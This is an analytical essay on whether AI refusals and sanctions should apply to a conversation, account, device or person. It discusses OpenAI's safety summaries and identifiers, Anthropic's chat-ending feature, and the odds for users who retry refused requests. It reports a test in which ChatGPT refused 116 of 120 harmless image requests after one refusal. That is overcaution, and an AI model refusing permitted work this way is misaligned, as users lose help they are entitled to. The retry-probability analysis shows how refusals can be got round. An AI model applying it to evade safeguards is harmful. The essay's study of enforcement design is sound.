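# Choosing the unit of enforcement for AI refusals and sanctions

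## Refusals, sanctions and the four scopes

Companies that offer AI chatbots forbid some uses of them, such as planning violence, running frauds or developing weapons. They enforce these rules with refusals and sanctions. A refusal turns down one request, either because the model declines it or because a filter around the model blocks it. A sanction limits what the user can do later, and ranges from a warning to a permanent ban. The scope of a refusal or sanction, or its unit of enforcement, is what it applies to. The four main candidates are the conversation, the account, the device and the person. For example, a refusal might apply to one conversation only, or it might also apply to the user's next one, and a ban might cover a login, a laptop or a person.

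For example, a user asks a chatbot how to get into a locked phone, and the model refuses because the phone may belong to someone else. The user then opens a new chat and asks again.

If a refusal applies only to the conversation, the user can start a new chat and try again. Models do not always answer the same question the same way, so each new try raises the user's overall chance of getting an answer. Suppose the model refuses a request 95% of the time and each chat is independent. The chance that it refuses ten times in a row is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so a user who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of getting at least one answer.

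If the refusal attaches to the account, a second request counts as a repeat. The company could pass the model a note about the first one, or record a strike, meaning a violation that counts towards a sanction. The user would need another account to escape that history. If the refusal attaches to the device, switching accounts on the same laptop won't help, but the refusal will also apply to a sister who borrows the laptop. If it attaches to the person, a new laptop won't help either, provided the company can tell who is using it, which it usually can't without asking.

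DeVilling (2026), in *The Violation State*, measured something close to the first half of this case. DeVilling opened 30 chats in ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.1, by uploading a watermarked property photograph and asking ChatGPT to remove the watermark. ChatGPT refused. DeVilling then asked in the same chats for four harmless pictures, including a kitchen and a coffee cup, and ChatGPT refused 116 of those 120 requests. In ten control chats without the watermark request, it refused none of 40. Requests for a short computer program succeeded every time, so the block covered only images, and the one remedy DeVilling found was to start a new chat. This was one person testing one product on one day in November 2025, and the experiment can't show whether the conversation carried a hidden flag or the model was responding to the earlier refusals in the chat. Either way, for the user, the refusal reached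 much too far within the conversation but didn't carry over to a new one.

### Why the new chat starts clean

A language model produces each answer from its context, which is the text it is given: the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and any files or notes the service adds. A session is one conversation with its own context. By default, that context includes nothing from other sessions, so if the second request for help with the locked phone comes in a new session, the model has no record of the first.

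Memory features now qualify that default. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude has memory on by default for individual users, free and paying, and carries details such as their job, projects and preferred style into new chats. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* states that ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps. These features were designed to save people from repeating themselves, not to record refusals, and users can turn them off.

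OpenAI makes one exception to the off switch. Its *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* warns that ChatGPT may use limited context from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations, even in a temporary chat without personalisation. OpenAI does this with short notes it calls safety summaries. According to its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), these cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others for now, so a case involving a locked phone would not normally qualify.

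The company knows much more than the model does. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists names, contact details, dates of birth, payment information, network addresses and device identifiers among the data it collects, along with anything a user provides to prove identity or age. The company can also compare conversations. Anthropic writes in its constitution for Claude that it can see patterns across many interactions that a single conversation may not reveal. So the system that decides on the spot whether to help with the phone has the least information about who is asking, and the people with the records usually get involved later, if at all.

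### What the model decides and what the platform decides

Within a conversation, the model can refuse a request, and in some products it can also end the chat. For example, Anthropic lets certain Claude models end an abusive chat, after which the user can immediately start another. Filters work at the same level. OpenAI runs automated tools on prompts and replies, and when they detect a problem, they usually warn the user or block the answer. A user may not be able to tell a filter's block from the model's own refusal, but the difference hardly matters for scope, because either way one request has failed and the account is unaffected.

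The platform decides on any measure that outlasts the conversation. OpenAI distinguishes three measures in its help pages. An account warning tells the user that some activity may have broken the rules, but doesn't restrict anything by itself. A temporary safety suspension limits access for a set time and then ends automatically; the general term for this is a cooldown. A permanent closure is a ban, a block with no set end. OpenAI also disables some accounts until the holder completes an identity or age check, which feels much like a suspension to the holder but doesn't imply wrongdoing.

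Some sanctions are milder, such as stopping a user from sharing ChatGPT conversations by link, an example OpenAI gives in its 2024 report under the European Union's rules for online platforms. The choice of measure depends partly on the severity of the violation and the user's track record. Older platforms developed a much wider range of measures. *Content Moderation Remedies*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, describes dozens that internet services had used and argues against treating the matter as a choice between removing something and leaving it alone. A review in the online law journal Jotwell counts 36 measures short of removal and notes that Goldman separates action against a piece of content from action against the account that posted it. This distinction applies fairly well to chatbots, where a refusal acts on content and a sanction acts on whoever asked for it.

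Mistakes at the two levels also have different consequences. If the model wrongly refuses the owner of the locked phone, the owner is annoyed but can explain and perhaps get an answer a minute later. If the platform wrongly suspends the owner's account, the owner can no longer reach the model to explain.

### Three choices that people run together

Arguments about whether an AI service should "remember" a refusal tend to mix up three decisions that the company has to make. The first is which activity to examine when judging whether someone is misusing the service, which is called the evidence scope. The second is what, if anything, to tell the model about that activity. The third is what the sanction applies to.

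Choosing one of these scopes doesn't determine the others. A company could review a month of someone's chats and refuse only the next request. It could also ban an account over a single file, as OpenAI does when someone uploads child sexual abuse material. It could count every refusal across every session without giving the model the count.

OpenAI's checks on businesses that build products on its models show that the three can differ in practice. Suppose a tutoring company builds its app on GPT-5, and one student keeps asking the app about dangerous chemistry. The student is an end user, someone who reaches the model through another company's product. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, OpenAI first classifies each individual request by risk, then tracks the results by organisation. If the tutoring company's traffic repeatedly reaches the high-risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error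 and sends the company a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole company's access to GPT-5, so the other students lose the tutor too.

The tutoring company can avoid this by sending a safety identifier with each request. This stable code, usually a hash of an email address or an internal user number, lets OpenAI tell end users apart without learning who they are. In high-confidence cases, OpenAI then blocks only that code. The evidence is therefore a message, the count is kept for the organisation, and the block applies to one student. The model doesn't need to be told anything, because OpenAI can stop the request before any of the answer appears.

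For ChatGPT itself, the evidence scope can be wide. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that when automated systems flag an account or a conversation, trained reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and at relevant patterns of behaviour over time. *Magnet* (2026), a paper on misuse detection, gives a good reason to look that far. It found that a user can assemble something harmful from innocent-looking subtasks spread over separate sessions, which a check on any single session would miss. The sanction can be wide as well. An OpenAI ban may cover the user's other accounts and attempts to open new ones, so it is aimed at the person, although the company can only disable accounts.

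Keeping the three choices separate helps when people object to one of them. Someone who dislikes a company reading back through old chats is objecting to the evidence scope, and a shorter ban would not resolve that objection. Someone who thinks the model should be warier of a returning user is asking to change what the model is told, which might not require a ban.

### Five tests for a scope

How much misuse a scope stops depends on whether harmful projects get any further, including with help from other services, and companies can observe only part of that. The number of refusals or bans a company issues is a poor measure of the misuse stopped. If the model refuses a user three times and helps on the fourth, the user has got what they came for, but the company's log records three successes.

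The measure also hits harmless people. A false positive is a harmless user or request that the system treats as harmful, like the coffee cup in DeVilling's chats. The share of flagged users who are false positives depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all users or requests that are harmful. For example, a service might have 100,000 users, of whom one in a thousand means harm. If its detector catches 90% of the harmful users and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags 90 harmful users and 999 harmless ones, so about 8% of the people it flags mean harm.

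Waiting for a second flag helps less than it seems to, because the detector's mistakes are rarely independent. If they were, a second round would leave about 81 harmful users and only 10 harmless ones. But someone who has forgotten the passcode to their own phone will ask again in the new chat, in nearly the same words, and the same detector will probably make the same mistake. Asking twice shows that a person wants an answer, which is true of honest people too. This is the main reason to be careful about carrying a refusal forward. It matters more as the scope grows, because 999 mistaken refusals are a nuisance, but the same number of mistaken bans may deprive people of a tool they need for work.

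The burden of returning is easier to see. It is the money, time or effort a user needs to get back to where they were before the measure. For a conversation, that is one click. For the other scopes, it depends on what the company requires of new users and how well it recognises returning ones. The burden deters only people for whom it outweighs the expected gain, so one that puts off a bored teenager may be a business expense for a fraudster.

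Wider scopes tend to need more data. A company can confine a refusal to one chat without knowing anything about the user, but to ban a person it needs some way to recognize them again. The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that since July 2026 the policy has allowed Anthropic to require a government ID and a selfie from some users. But the relation is loose. The safety identifier lets OpenAI block a single student using only a code, because the tutoring company holds the student's name.

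The last test is how easily a mistake can be corrected. OpenAI accepts appeals against warnings, suspensions and closures, normally through a link in the email that announces them. Blocking a safety identifier does best at sparing the other students and requires very little data, but OpenAI currently cannot reverse the block, even if it has misjudged the student.

The scopes don't quite form a single order in which each wider scope catches more misuse but has greater drawbacks. One account holds many conversations and one person may hold several accounts, but devices don't fit this order, since a family can share one computer and a single user can own four. A company also never acts on a device or a person directly. It acts on an identifier, a piece of data it uses to recognise the same device or person again, and the match can be poor. The table lists the usual identifiers.

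| Scope | What the measure attaches to | Typical identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | One session and the text in its context | The service's own record of that chat |
| Account | One login, or an organisation's account with everyone who uses it | Email address and login details; an organisation ID; for an end user, a safety identifier |
| Device | One phone or computer, or the network address it connects from | Device identifiers, cookies and browser details; the IP address |
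| Person | One human being, across all accounts and devices | Name and date of birth, payment details, or a government ID with a selfie |

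## The conversation as the scope

A refusal that applies to a single conversation needs no separate system to record violations or look up accounts. The refusal stays in the context, so the model reads it again before every later reply in that chat. If the owner of the locked phone replies "but it's my own phone", the model reads both the refusal and the claim of ownership before it answers.

Earlier text in a conversation can make a model more or less likely to refuse the next request. A good explanation may turn a refusal into help. But a refusal can also make another one more likely, because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. A filter can have the same effect if it reads the whole conversation, not just the latest message. These effects don't carry over to a new chat.

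Microsoft once used that clean start as a safety measure. In February 2023, soon after it launched Bing Chat, long conversations were producing hostile and bizarre replies. Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day, explaining that very long sessions could confuse the model. After the fifth exchange, the user had to start again with an empty context. Microsoft relaxed the caps in steps over the following months. The session cap was meant to control the model's behaviour more than the user's, and it worked by deleting the history that a conversation-level refusal depends on.

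### When earlier messages should count

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, gives an example in which earlier messages should affect later responses. If a user asks how to whittle a knife, Claude should explain. If the user says they want to do it to kill their sister, Claude should withhold the instructions and may respond to the stated intention. Claude is then allowed, but not required, to be "more wary for the remainder of the interaction", even if the user says it was a joke or moves on. Being wary doesn't mean refusing everything, so Claude could still help the same user with a tax return.

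A thought experiment in the constitution also helps explain why the wariness is reasonable. Claude usually can't check who it is talking to, so Askell and colleagues suggest that it imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the reply that works best across all of them. This makes a reply more like a policy than a verdict on one person. The context changes who those 1,000 people are. Suppose one in 10,000 people who ask about whittling means to hurt someone, compared with one in 20 of those who mention killing a sister. If the user then says it was a joke, the figure might fall to one in 50, which is still 200 times the rate for the plain question.

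Opening a new chat mainly undoes refusals that depended on context. Askell and colleagues write that Claude should decline certain requests even if only one user in a million would use the answer to harm others. Such a refusal doesn't depend on anything the user has said about themselves, so it should be the same in a new chat. The whittling refusal, however, rests entirely on the remark about the sister. If that user opens a new chat and asks only how to whittle a knife, Claude has no reason to refuse, and by the constitution's reasoning it should answer.

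Very little is lost with whittling, since any library has the instructions. The loss would matter more with a request that is harmless from most people but seriously dangerous from a few. Askell and colleagues accept that Claude will make some mistakes in grey areas, and write that it need not be the last line of defence because Anthropic and the businesses that use Claude can have their own safeguards. That is a sensible position for a model that has access to one conversation at a time, but it depends on someone else being able to look across conversations.

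### How far one refusal spread in ChatGPT

Earlier messages had far too much influence in DeVilling's experiment. After ChatGPT refused to remove a watermark, it also refused 116 of 120 harmless image requests.

DeVilling ran the test by hand in the ChatGPT web interface on 14 November 2025. Each of the 30 main chats began with a watermarked photograph from a property listing and a request to remove the white text. In early trials, ChatGPT had sometimes refused this and offered to draw a clean version of the room instead. The second message in every main chat therefore asked for that drawing, and ChatGPT refused that as well. DeVilling then asked for four images, always in the same order: a modern kitchen, a cosy bedroom, an abstract pattern in blue and gold, and a coffee cup on a table. The last request was for a program to calculate mortgage payments, which ChatGPT always wrote. The ten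 control chats began with the kitchen request.

The subject of the picture seems to have made no difference to whether ChatGPT refused. It refused the kitchen and the bedroom in 29 chats each, the abstract pattern in 28 and the coffee cup in all 30. If it had been judging each request by its likeness to the photograph, it should have refused the kitchen most often and the coffee cup least often.

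The kitchen request gives the cleanest comparison, with 29 refusals in 30 chats against none in the ten control chats. By the time a user reached the coffee cup, the chat usually contained several more refusals, so the 120 requests are not 120 independent tests. Even for the kitchen, the control chats had no photograph, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the refusal from the effect of having a watermarked picture in the conversation. A third group of chats, with the same photograph and a harmless question about it, would have separated the two.

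DeVilling offers two explanations. ChatGPT may have set a hidden flag on the conversation after the first refusal and then blocked every image until the chat ended. Or the image filter may have processed the whole conversation and wrongly treated each new request as part of the old one. The second explanation fits better because a simple flag should also have blocked the four images that got through, but it doesn't obviously predict that a request for a coffee cup would do worse than one for a kitchen.

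If a flag causes the problem, the company can give the flag an expiry time or limit it to one subject, but if the text itself is the cause, the company has to change what the filter reads or how it reads it.

In 13 of the 30 chats, ChatGPT told DeVilling that the earlier requests were probably causing the block, and four times it suggested starting a new conversation. This is weak evidence that the conversation had some influence, since a model may not have access to why the filter blocked a request and can still produce a plausible explanation. At other times ChatGPT suggested trying a different prompt, which would almost certainly have failed.

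The paper has some inconsistencies. It reports four successful images in its results but three in its plans for further work, and it gives the refusal rate as 97.5% in one place and 96.67% everywhere else. A breakdown by time adds up to 117 refusals instead of 116. These discrepancies would fit an earlier count of three successes that DeVilling later corrected in most places. The paper also mentions three users who asked whether their account was flagged, although DeVilling was the only tester. None of these problems undermines the difference between 116 refusals in 120 and none in 40.

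The claim that the effect did not fade is less well supported. DeVilling found about the same refusal rate in the first two minutes as after five minutes, and reports that ChatGPT refused 47 of the 48 images requested after a pause for usage limits. But the analysis of fading covers all 120 requests, and according to a note elsewhere in the paper, DeVilling did not systematically record times in the first 20 chats.

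Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on a newer model. OpenAI may have fixed the behaviour since, and other companies' chatbots may never have had it.

### Thirty refusals and no warning

Each of DeVilling's 30 chats contained a request that broke the rules, yet no warning arrived and every new chat behaved like the first. DeVilling took this to suggest that ChatGPT's safety system works only within a session, but acknowledged that a slower account-level system might exist.

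The second reading is much better. OpenAI's help pages describe account warnings, suspensions and closures, so some account-level system does exist. The experiment shows only that this system took no visible action in this case, which could have several ordinary explanations. Removing a watermark is a minor offence next to planning an attack, and ChatGPT had refused every time, so a reviewer had little to worry about. The system may have counted all 30 requests without reaching its threshold for action, in which case the user would have seen nothing. It may also rely on staff who would have looked at the account a week later.

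DeVilling's sample of thirty chats is also small for studying what happens to accounts, though it is a fair size for studying what happens inside a chat. One tester ran all thirty on one day, presumably from one account.

### When the model ends the chat

A model that has refused several times can also end the conversation. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 this ability in its consumer apps in August 2025. Claude may use it only when the user asks it to end the chat, or as a last resort when several attempts to redirect the user have failed and there is no hope of a productive exchange. Anthropic expected that almost no users would see this happen, even when discussing very controversial subjects. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* lends this a little support, because its reporter tried to provoke Claude into ending a chat at launch and Claude kept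 chatting.

Anthropic's main reason was the model's possible welfare. The company says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, meaning whether its interests matter for their own sake, but it wanted a precaution with little downside in case they do. Before releasing Opus 4, it tested how the model responded to harmful requests, such as those for sexual content involving children or help with large-scale violence. Claude showed a strong preference against such tasks and what Anthropic called apparent distress when real users persisted. It also tended to leave simulated conversations when it could. The tests couldn't show whether this behaviour reflects any experience.

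Anthropic makes one exception, directing Claude not to end a chat when the user may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. Someone in a crisis may well be abusive and ignore every attempt at redirection, so without the exception the feature could cut off the people who most need a reply.

An ended chat has little effect on everyone else. The user can't send new messages in that conversation, but their other conversations are unaffected and they can start a new one immediately. They can also edit an earlier message in the closed chat and continue on a new branch. Anthropic allowed this so that people would not lose long conversations they cared about. The measure therefore closes only the branch that went wrong, which is slightly less than the whole conversation.

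Ending only the current conversation is poorly suited to stopping misuse, because a user who wanted dangerous information could start a new one within seconds. It makes more sense as a way to end an unpleasant exchange. For that purpose, it is fine that the user can start again, provided the next exchange is better.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", a change the company announced on 8 October 2026 and put into effect on 12 November. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reports that the rule applies only in extreme cases where users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose, and that it exempts ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes and model testing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) reports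 that ending the conversation remains the primary response in the Claude app and in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Such a user could now lose their account as well, even if Anthropic doesn't plan to start with a ban. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, points out that the rule doesn't explicitly mention bans, but the policy it belongs to has a general enforcement clause. If Anthropic suspects any violation, it may warn the user or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. In 2025 an ended chat had no consequences outside that chat, but the behaviour that led to it can now also count against the account.

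Under the same policy, a block by Anthropic's automatic safeguards is not by itself a sign of a violation. The coffee-cup requests in DeVilling's chats show why a company would want that rule. If every block counted as a violation, one bad filter could get harmless users banned.

### What a new chat is worth to a persistent user

The earlier example of ten tries follows a general formula. If each attempt independently has a chance p of getting an answer, the chance of at least one answer in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the model refuses 97% of the time, p is 0.03, and 20 attempts give a 46% chance of an answer.

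| Refusal rate per attempt | Chance of an answer in 20 attempts | Chance of an answer in 100 attempts | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 46% | 95% | 23 |
| 99% | 18% | 63% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 2% | 10% | 693 |

Refusal rates that look almost the same can give very different protection. Raising the rate from 97% to 99.9% increases the number of attempts needed for an even chance of success from 23 to 693. Someone typing by hand might make 23 attempts in a short sitting but is unlikely to make 693. Software could send that many quickly, though the company can easily notice a burst of near-identical requests.

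Small tests can't distinguish these rates. ChatGPT refused the watermark request in all 30 of DeVilling's reported chats, but a model that let through 3% of such requests would still refuse 30 in a row about 40% of the time.

Real attempts aren't independent. The first reason, which favours the company, is that an average refusal rate combines requests with different chances of success. Suppose half of all harmful requests never succeed and the other half succeed 6% of the time. The average is still 3%, but after 20 attempts about 35% of users have an answer, not the 46% given by the formula. If 3% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, trying again achieves nothing. When requests differ like this, the formula overstates the value of repeating the same one. It also does so when a filter always gives the same verdict on the same text.

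However, people can also change their request between attempts. A refusal often reveals something about what triggered it, and a determined user can use that to revise the next attempt. Their tenth try may then be more likely to succeed than their first, and the formula understates their chance of success. Which effect is larger depends on the request and the person. The first tends to matter more for a curious teenager who pastes in the same sentence five times, and the second for a professional fraudster.

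One attempt may also affect the next through measures the company applies across conversations. Memory, or a safety note about the earlier refusal, could make the model more careful in the next chat. A strike limit could end the series before the twentieth attempt. Anthropic's policy prohibits intentionally bypassing its safeguards, so a long run of attempts may break the rules even though a single blocked attempt does not. If the conversation is the only scope, none of these measures applies, and a user can keep trying for as long as they like.

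A user may need more than one answer. If a project requires ten separate answers and each attempt at one has a 3% chance of success, the user should expect to make more than 300 attempts. A single leaked answer does the most damage when it is useful by itself.

### Cheap mistakes

The main advantage of the conversation as a scope is that mistakes usually do little harm. If the model wrongly refuses a request, the user can explain or start again without writing to anyone or waiting for a decision, which is quicker than correcting a mistake under any other scope.

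Limiting a refusal to the conversation requires very little data, because the refusal is already in the text the model reads. Companies may store chats for other reasons, but this measure doesn't require them to. If the user's sister borrows the laptop and opens a new chat, the refusal doesn't apply to her.

These advantages shrink when the user doesn't know how far the measure reaches. DeVilling only had to open a new chat, but ChatGPT's refusals cited its content policies and mostly didn't indicate that the problem was confined to the current one. A designer who had discussed a competitor's photographs in the morning could easily have concluded that ChatGPT no longer drew kitchens, or that the account was in trouble. Telling the user that the block covers only this conversation would prevent much of this confusion. A new chat also means leaving behind the contents of the old one, which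 may be several hours of work. Anthropic addresses this by letting users edit earlier messages.

People with bad intentions would also learn from that sentence that they can try again, but most of them will work that out anyway. The scope mainly stops people who accept the first refusal: the impulsive, the mildly curious and those who weren't sure the request was acceptable. Outsiders can't easily judge how many harmful users are in that group, but a company could estimate it fairly well from its own logs by counting how often refused users open a new chat and ask again.

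## Carrying an earlier refusal into a new session

A company that has refused a user in one chat can handle the same user's next chat in four ways. It can give the model no record of what happened. It can rely on the ordinary memory feature, which may or may not retrieve the old chat. It can show the model a safety note, a short record of earlier safety-relevant behaviour. Or it can keep the record in a monitoring system outside the model, where only the company can see it.

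### Who writes the record and who can read it

If the model gets no record of the earlier refusal, nobody has to write, store or correct one. The company may still have the old chat on its servers, but the model treats a second request for help with a locked phone as if it were the first. This lets the phone's owner try again, but also a thief.

ChatGPT's ordinary memory stores details that users ask it to save and others that ChatGPT predicts will be useful. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, correct it and delete entries, although the summary can leave some details out. OpenAI gives no fixed lifetime for a saved memory. After a user deletes one, the company may keep a log of it for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

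A refusal can get into ChatGPT's memory by accident, because ChatGPT may draw on an old chat when it answers in a new one. This is close to useless as a safety measure. A user can delete the memory, turn the feature off or open an unpersonalised temporary chat. People with something to hide are the most likely to do this, so the record would mostly stay with people who never thought about it.

Users have much less control over a safety note. A separate model writes it, the company decides how long to keep it, and the user usually doesn't see it. Ideally, the note holds only a few facts about earlier risk. The model that answers the next request reads those facts along with the rest of its context.

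A monitor outside the model can store far more, including whole conversations, and people can check its findings before anyone acts on them. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI says that when it detects a user planning to harm others, it sends the conversations to a small trained team that can ban the account. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also mentions automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. A monitor can block an answer or prompt a warning or a ban, but it can't make the model's next answer slightly more careful.

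| Design | Who writes the record | What it holds | When it expires | Whether the user sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing to expire | Nothing to see |
| Ordinary memory | The assistant, sometimes at the user's request | Preferences, personal details, parts of past chats | When the user deletes it or the assistant updates it | Mostly, in the settings |
| Safety note | A separate safety model | A few facts about earlier risk | After a period the company sets | Usually not |
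| Outside monitor | Automated classifiers and human reviewers | Flags, reviewers' findings, often the chats themselves | When the company's retention rules require | Only if a warning or sanction follows |

A company can use more than one method. ChatGPT has ordinary memory, safety notes and outside monitoring. If a user has switched Memory off, the model has no record of an earlier refusal on a subject the safety notes don't cover.

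### OpenAI's safety summaries

In August 2025, after what it called heartbreaking cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises, OpenAI wrote that it was researching how to make the model respond properly when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another. On 14 May 2026, it announced a feature for this purpose, the safety summary, which is its version of the safety note.

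Safety summaries are meant for requests that seem ordinary unless read alongside an earlier conversation. Suppose a user tells ChatGPT on Monday that they want to hurt a former partner, then opens a new chat on Wednesday and asks how to find out where somebody works. Many people ask that question for ordinary reasons. Under OpenAI's design, a model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual summary of the relevant context from Monday's conversation. ChatGPT can take that summary into account on Wednesday if it is relevant to a serious safety concern.

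OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use this context by de-escalating, withholding harmful details or steering the user towards something safer, so a summary does not have to lead to a flat refusal. Mental health professionals, including psychologists and psychiatrists with expertise in forensic psychology and suicide prevention, advised on when to write a summary, how much of the earlier conversation matters and how long the model should consider it.

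OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time but doesn't say how long. They cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI can still use them when Memory is off.

A safety summary isn't really a record of a refusal. ChatGPT could refuse ten requests about a locked phone without producing a summary, and a conversation with no refusals might still lead to one.

OpenAI tested the changes on conversations that imitate high-risk situations and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. In tests across several conversations on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses improved by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. Within one long conversation, where the model can read the earlier messages directly, they improved by 16% for harm to others and by 50% for suicide and self-harm.

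These effects are probably substantial, but it is hard to say how substantial because OpenAI gives no baselines and doesn't say whether 52% is a relative gain or a rise in percentage points. A relative gain of 52% could take the model from 20% safe responses to about 30%, which would leave it failing most of the time, or from 60% to about 91%. Because a rate can't exceed 100%, the starting rate of safe responses for harm to others was at most 66% if the gain is relative, and at most 48% if it is in percentage points. So before the change, the model failed at least a third of these tests, which OpenAI had deliberately made hard.

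OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.878 on its standard self-harm test, but that is a different test and can't serve as the missing baseline. OpenAI both introduced the summaries and trained ChatGPT to use earlier context more carefully, and the published results don't separate the effects of these two changes.

OpenAI also scored the summaries themselves, in more than 4,000 evaluations. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality score is more worrying. It could mean that most summaries contained a small error or, if the scale starts at 1, that five in six were perfect and one in six was entirely wrong.

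OpenAI says little about false positives. It found that adding summaries left responses in everyday chats broadly comparable, and that users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without them. This suggests that a summary won't make responses to everyday requests worse. OpenAI publishes no result for a much harder test, an ambiguous request from a harmless person who has a summary on file.

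All of these figures come from OpenAI, and a related feature did badly in an outside test. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and received no parental alerts. This is weak evidence about safety summaries, because alerting a parent is a different decision from giving the model a note and may well have a higher threshold. It is still a decent reason to want someone outside the company to test the summaries.

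In May, OpenAI wrote that it might explore similar methods for biology or cyber safety, but it doesn't appear to have announced such an extension since. Its later changes concerned violence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarises a 30 October post in which OpenAI said that ChatGPT will be more conservative with information that could be misused when a user's recent chats show warning signs of possible violence. Bot Mutiny points out that OpenAI didn't define those signs. It is also unclear whether they will come from safety summaries.

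The same post included a form of carry-over that gives the model no information. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account if ChatGPT has ended several chats because the user seemed fixated on violence. OpenAI also promised a public safety report every six months from early 2027. But Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI hasn't listed the metrics, so the reports may not show how often these measures affect the wrong person.

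### What an earlier refusal is worth as evidence

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a model's view of a user should change when it learns of an earlier refusal, but the calculation requires probabilities that nobody has published, so the figures here are invented.

Suppose that one in 10,000 people who make an ambiguous but usually innocent request means harm, and that 30% of those users have an earlier refusal on record, compared with 0.5% of everyone else. Out of a million people making the request, 100 mean harm, and 30 of them have a refusal on record. About 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless people also have one. A user with an earlier refusal therefore has a 30 in 5,030 chance of meaning harm, or about 0.6%.

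Now suppose the record contains a stated wish to hurt someone. Again, 30% of the ill-meaning users have such a record, but only 0.01% of the others do. That makes 30 ill-meaning users and about 100 harmless ones, so the chance of harm is about 23%.

| What the model learns | Ill-meaning users with this record, per million | Harmless users with this record, per million | Chance that such a user means harm |
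|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| An earlier refusal | 30 | About 5,000 | 0.6% |
| A stated wish to hurt someone | 30 | About 100 | 23% |

The rule is easier to see in odds. The odds that a user is ill-meaning, once a record is known, equal the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the share of ill-meaning users with the record divided by the share of harmless users with it. For a refusal, it is 30% over 0.5%, or 60. For the stated wish, it is 30% over 0.01%, or 3,000. Both records pick up the same 30 ill-meaning people, and nearly all of the difference comes from how many harmless people they also pick up.

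The contents of the record therefore matter much more than the fact that the model refused. A refusal partly reflects the model, which may have misread the question or been unusually cautious. Refusals have also become a poorer guide to the user as training methods have changed. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved from classifying the user's intent towards judging whether the answer itself would be safe. A model trained that way may withhold a detail because it would be dangerous in anyone's hands, so its refusal is very weak evidence about the person who asked.

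A risk of 0.6% is still 60 times the original, which would matter for some requests. If a company is willing to answer at one in 10,000 but not at one in 200, an earlier refusal changes its decision. It would then turn away about 5,000 harmless people to stop 30. If it relied on the stated wish instead, it would turn away about 100 to stop the same 30, which most people would find easier to accept if the possible harm were serious.

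However, the 23% assumes that the note is accurate. If the model that writes the notes also takes a song lyric or a bad joke at face value and wrongly attributes a violent wish to one harmless user in 1,000, about 1,100 harmless users will have such a note. The chance that a user with such a note means harm then falls below 3%. The factuality score for OpenAI's summaries therefore deserves more attention than the relevance score.

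A clean record is almost no evidence that a user is safe. In this example, 70 of the 100 ill-meaning users have no note, so finding none lowers the chance of harm only from 0.01% to 0.007%. A model should not relax its usual caution because it sees no note.

### Why a model should know

People who say they want to hurt someone sometimes do, and opening a new chat doesn't change what they want. Yet Claude may be wary of the user who mentioned killing a sister only until that user starts a new chat. A shop assistant who heard the remark would still remember it when the customer came back after lunch. It's difficult to justify treating the same person differently because the chat is new.

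That is a good argument for passing on the remark, but a much weaker one for passing on the refusal, for the reasons in the table. Even the remark loses some context when it is passed on. In the original chat, the model can read the user's own words, the tone, and any later explanation that it was a joke. In the next chat, it may have only a line or two written by another model, so it should be less confident in its suspicion.

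Plans can also outlast a conversation. Rijo recounts the case of a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT for about two months to talk through killing his young son and attacking the police. OpenAI gave information to the FBI, which passed it to the Brazilian authorities. The farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and complains that investigators received only what the farmer typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If the accusation is true, a model with no record of earlier sessions would have missed much of what was going on. But if the lawyer is right that half a conversation can mislead, a two-line note carried into a new session could mislead too, because it leaves out even more.

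People abandon plans, and someone who was desperate in March may be well by June. A note therefore needs an expiry date, both for fairness and because old notes make recent ones less informative unless the model can see the dates and takes them into account. Suppose that 0.01% of harmless users say something alarming each month, and the company keeps its notes for a year instead of a month. The number of harmless people with a note rises from about 100 per million to about 1,200. If most ill-meaning people either act on a plan or abandon it fairly soon, the number of them with a note might rise only from 30 to 40. The chance that a user with a note means harm would then drop from 23% to about 3%.

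### Why a model should not know

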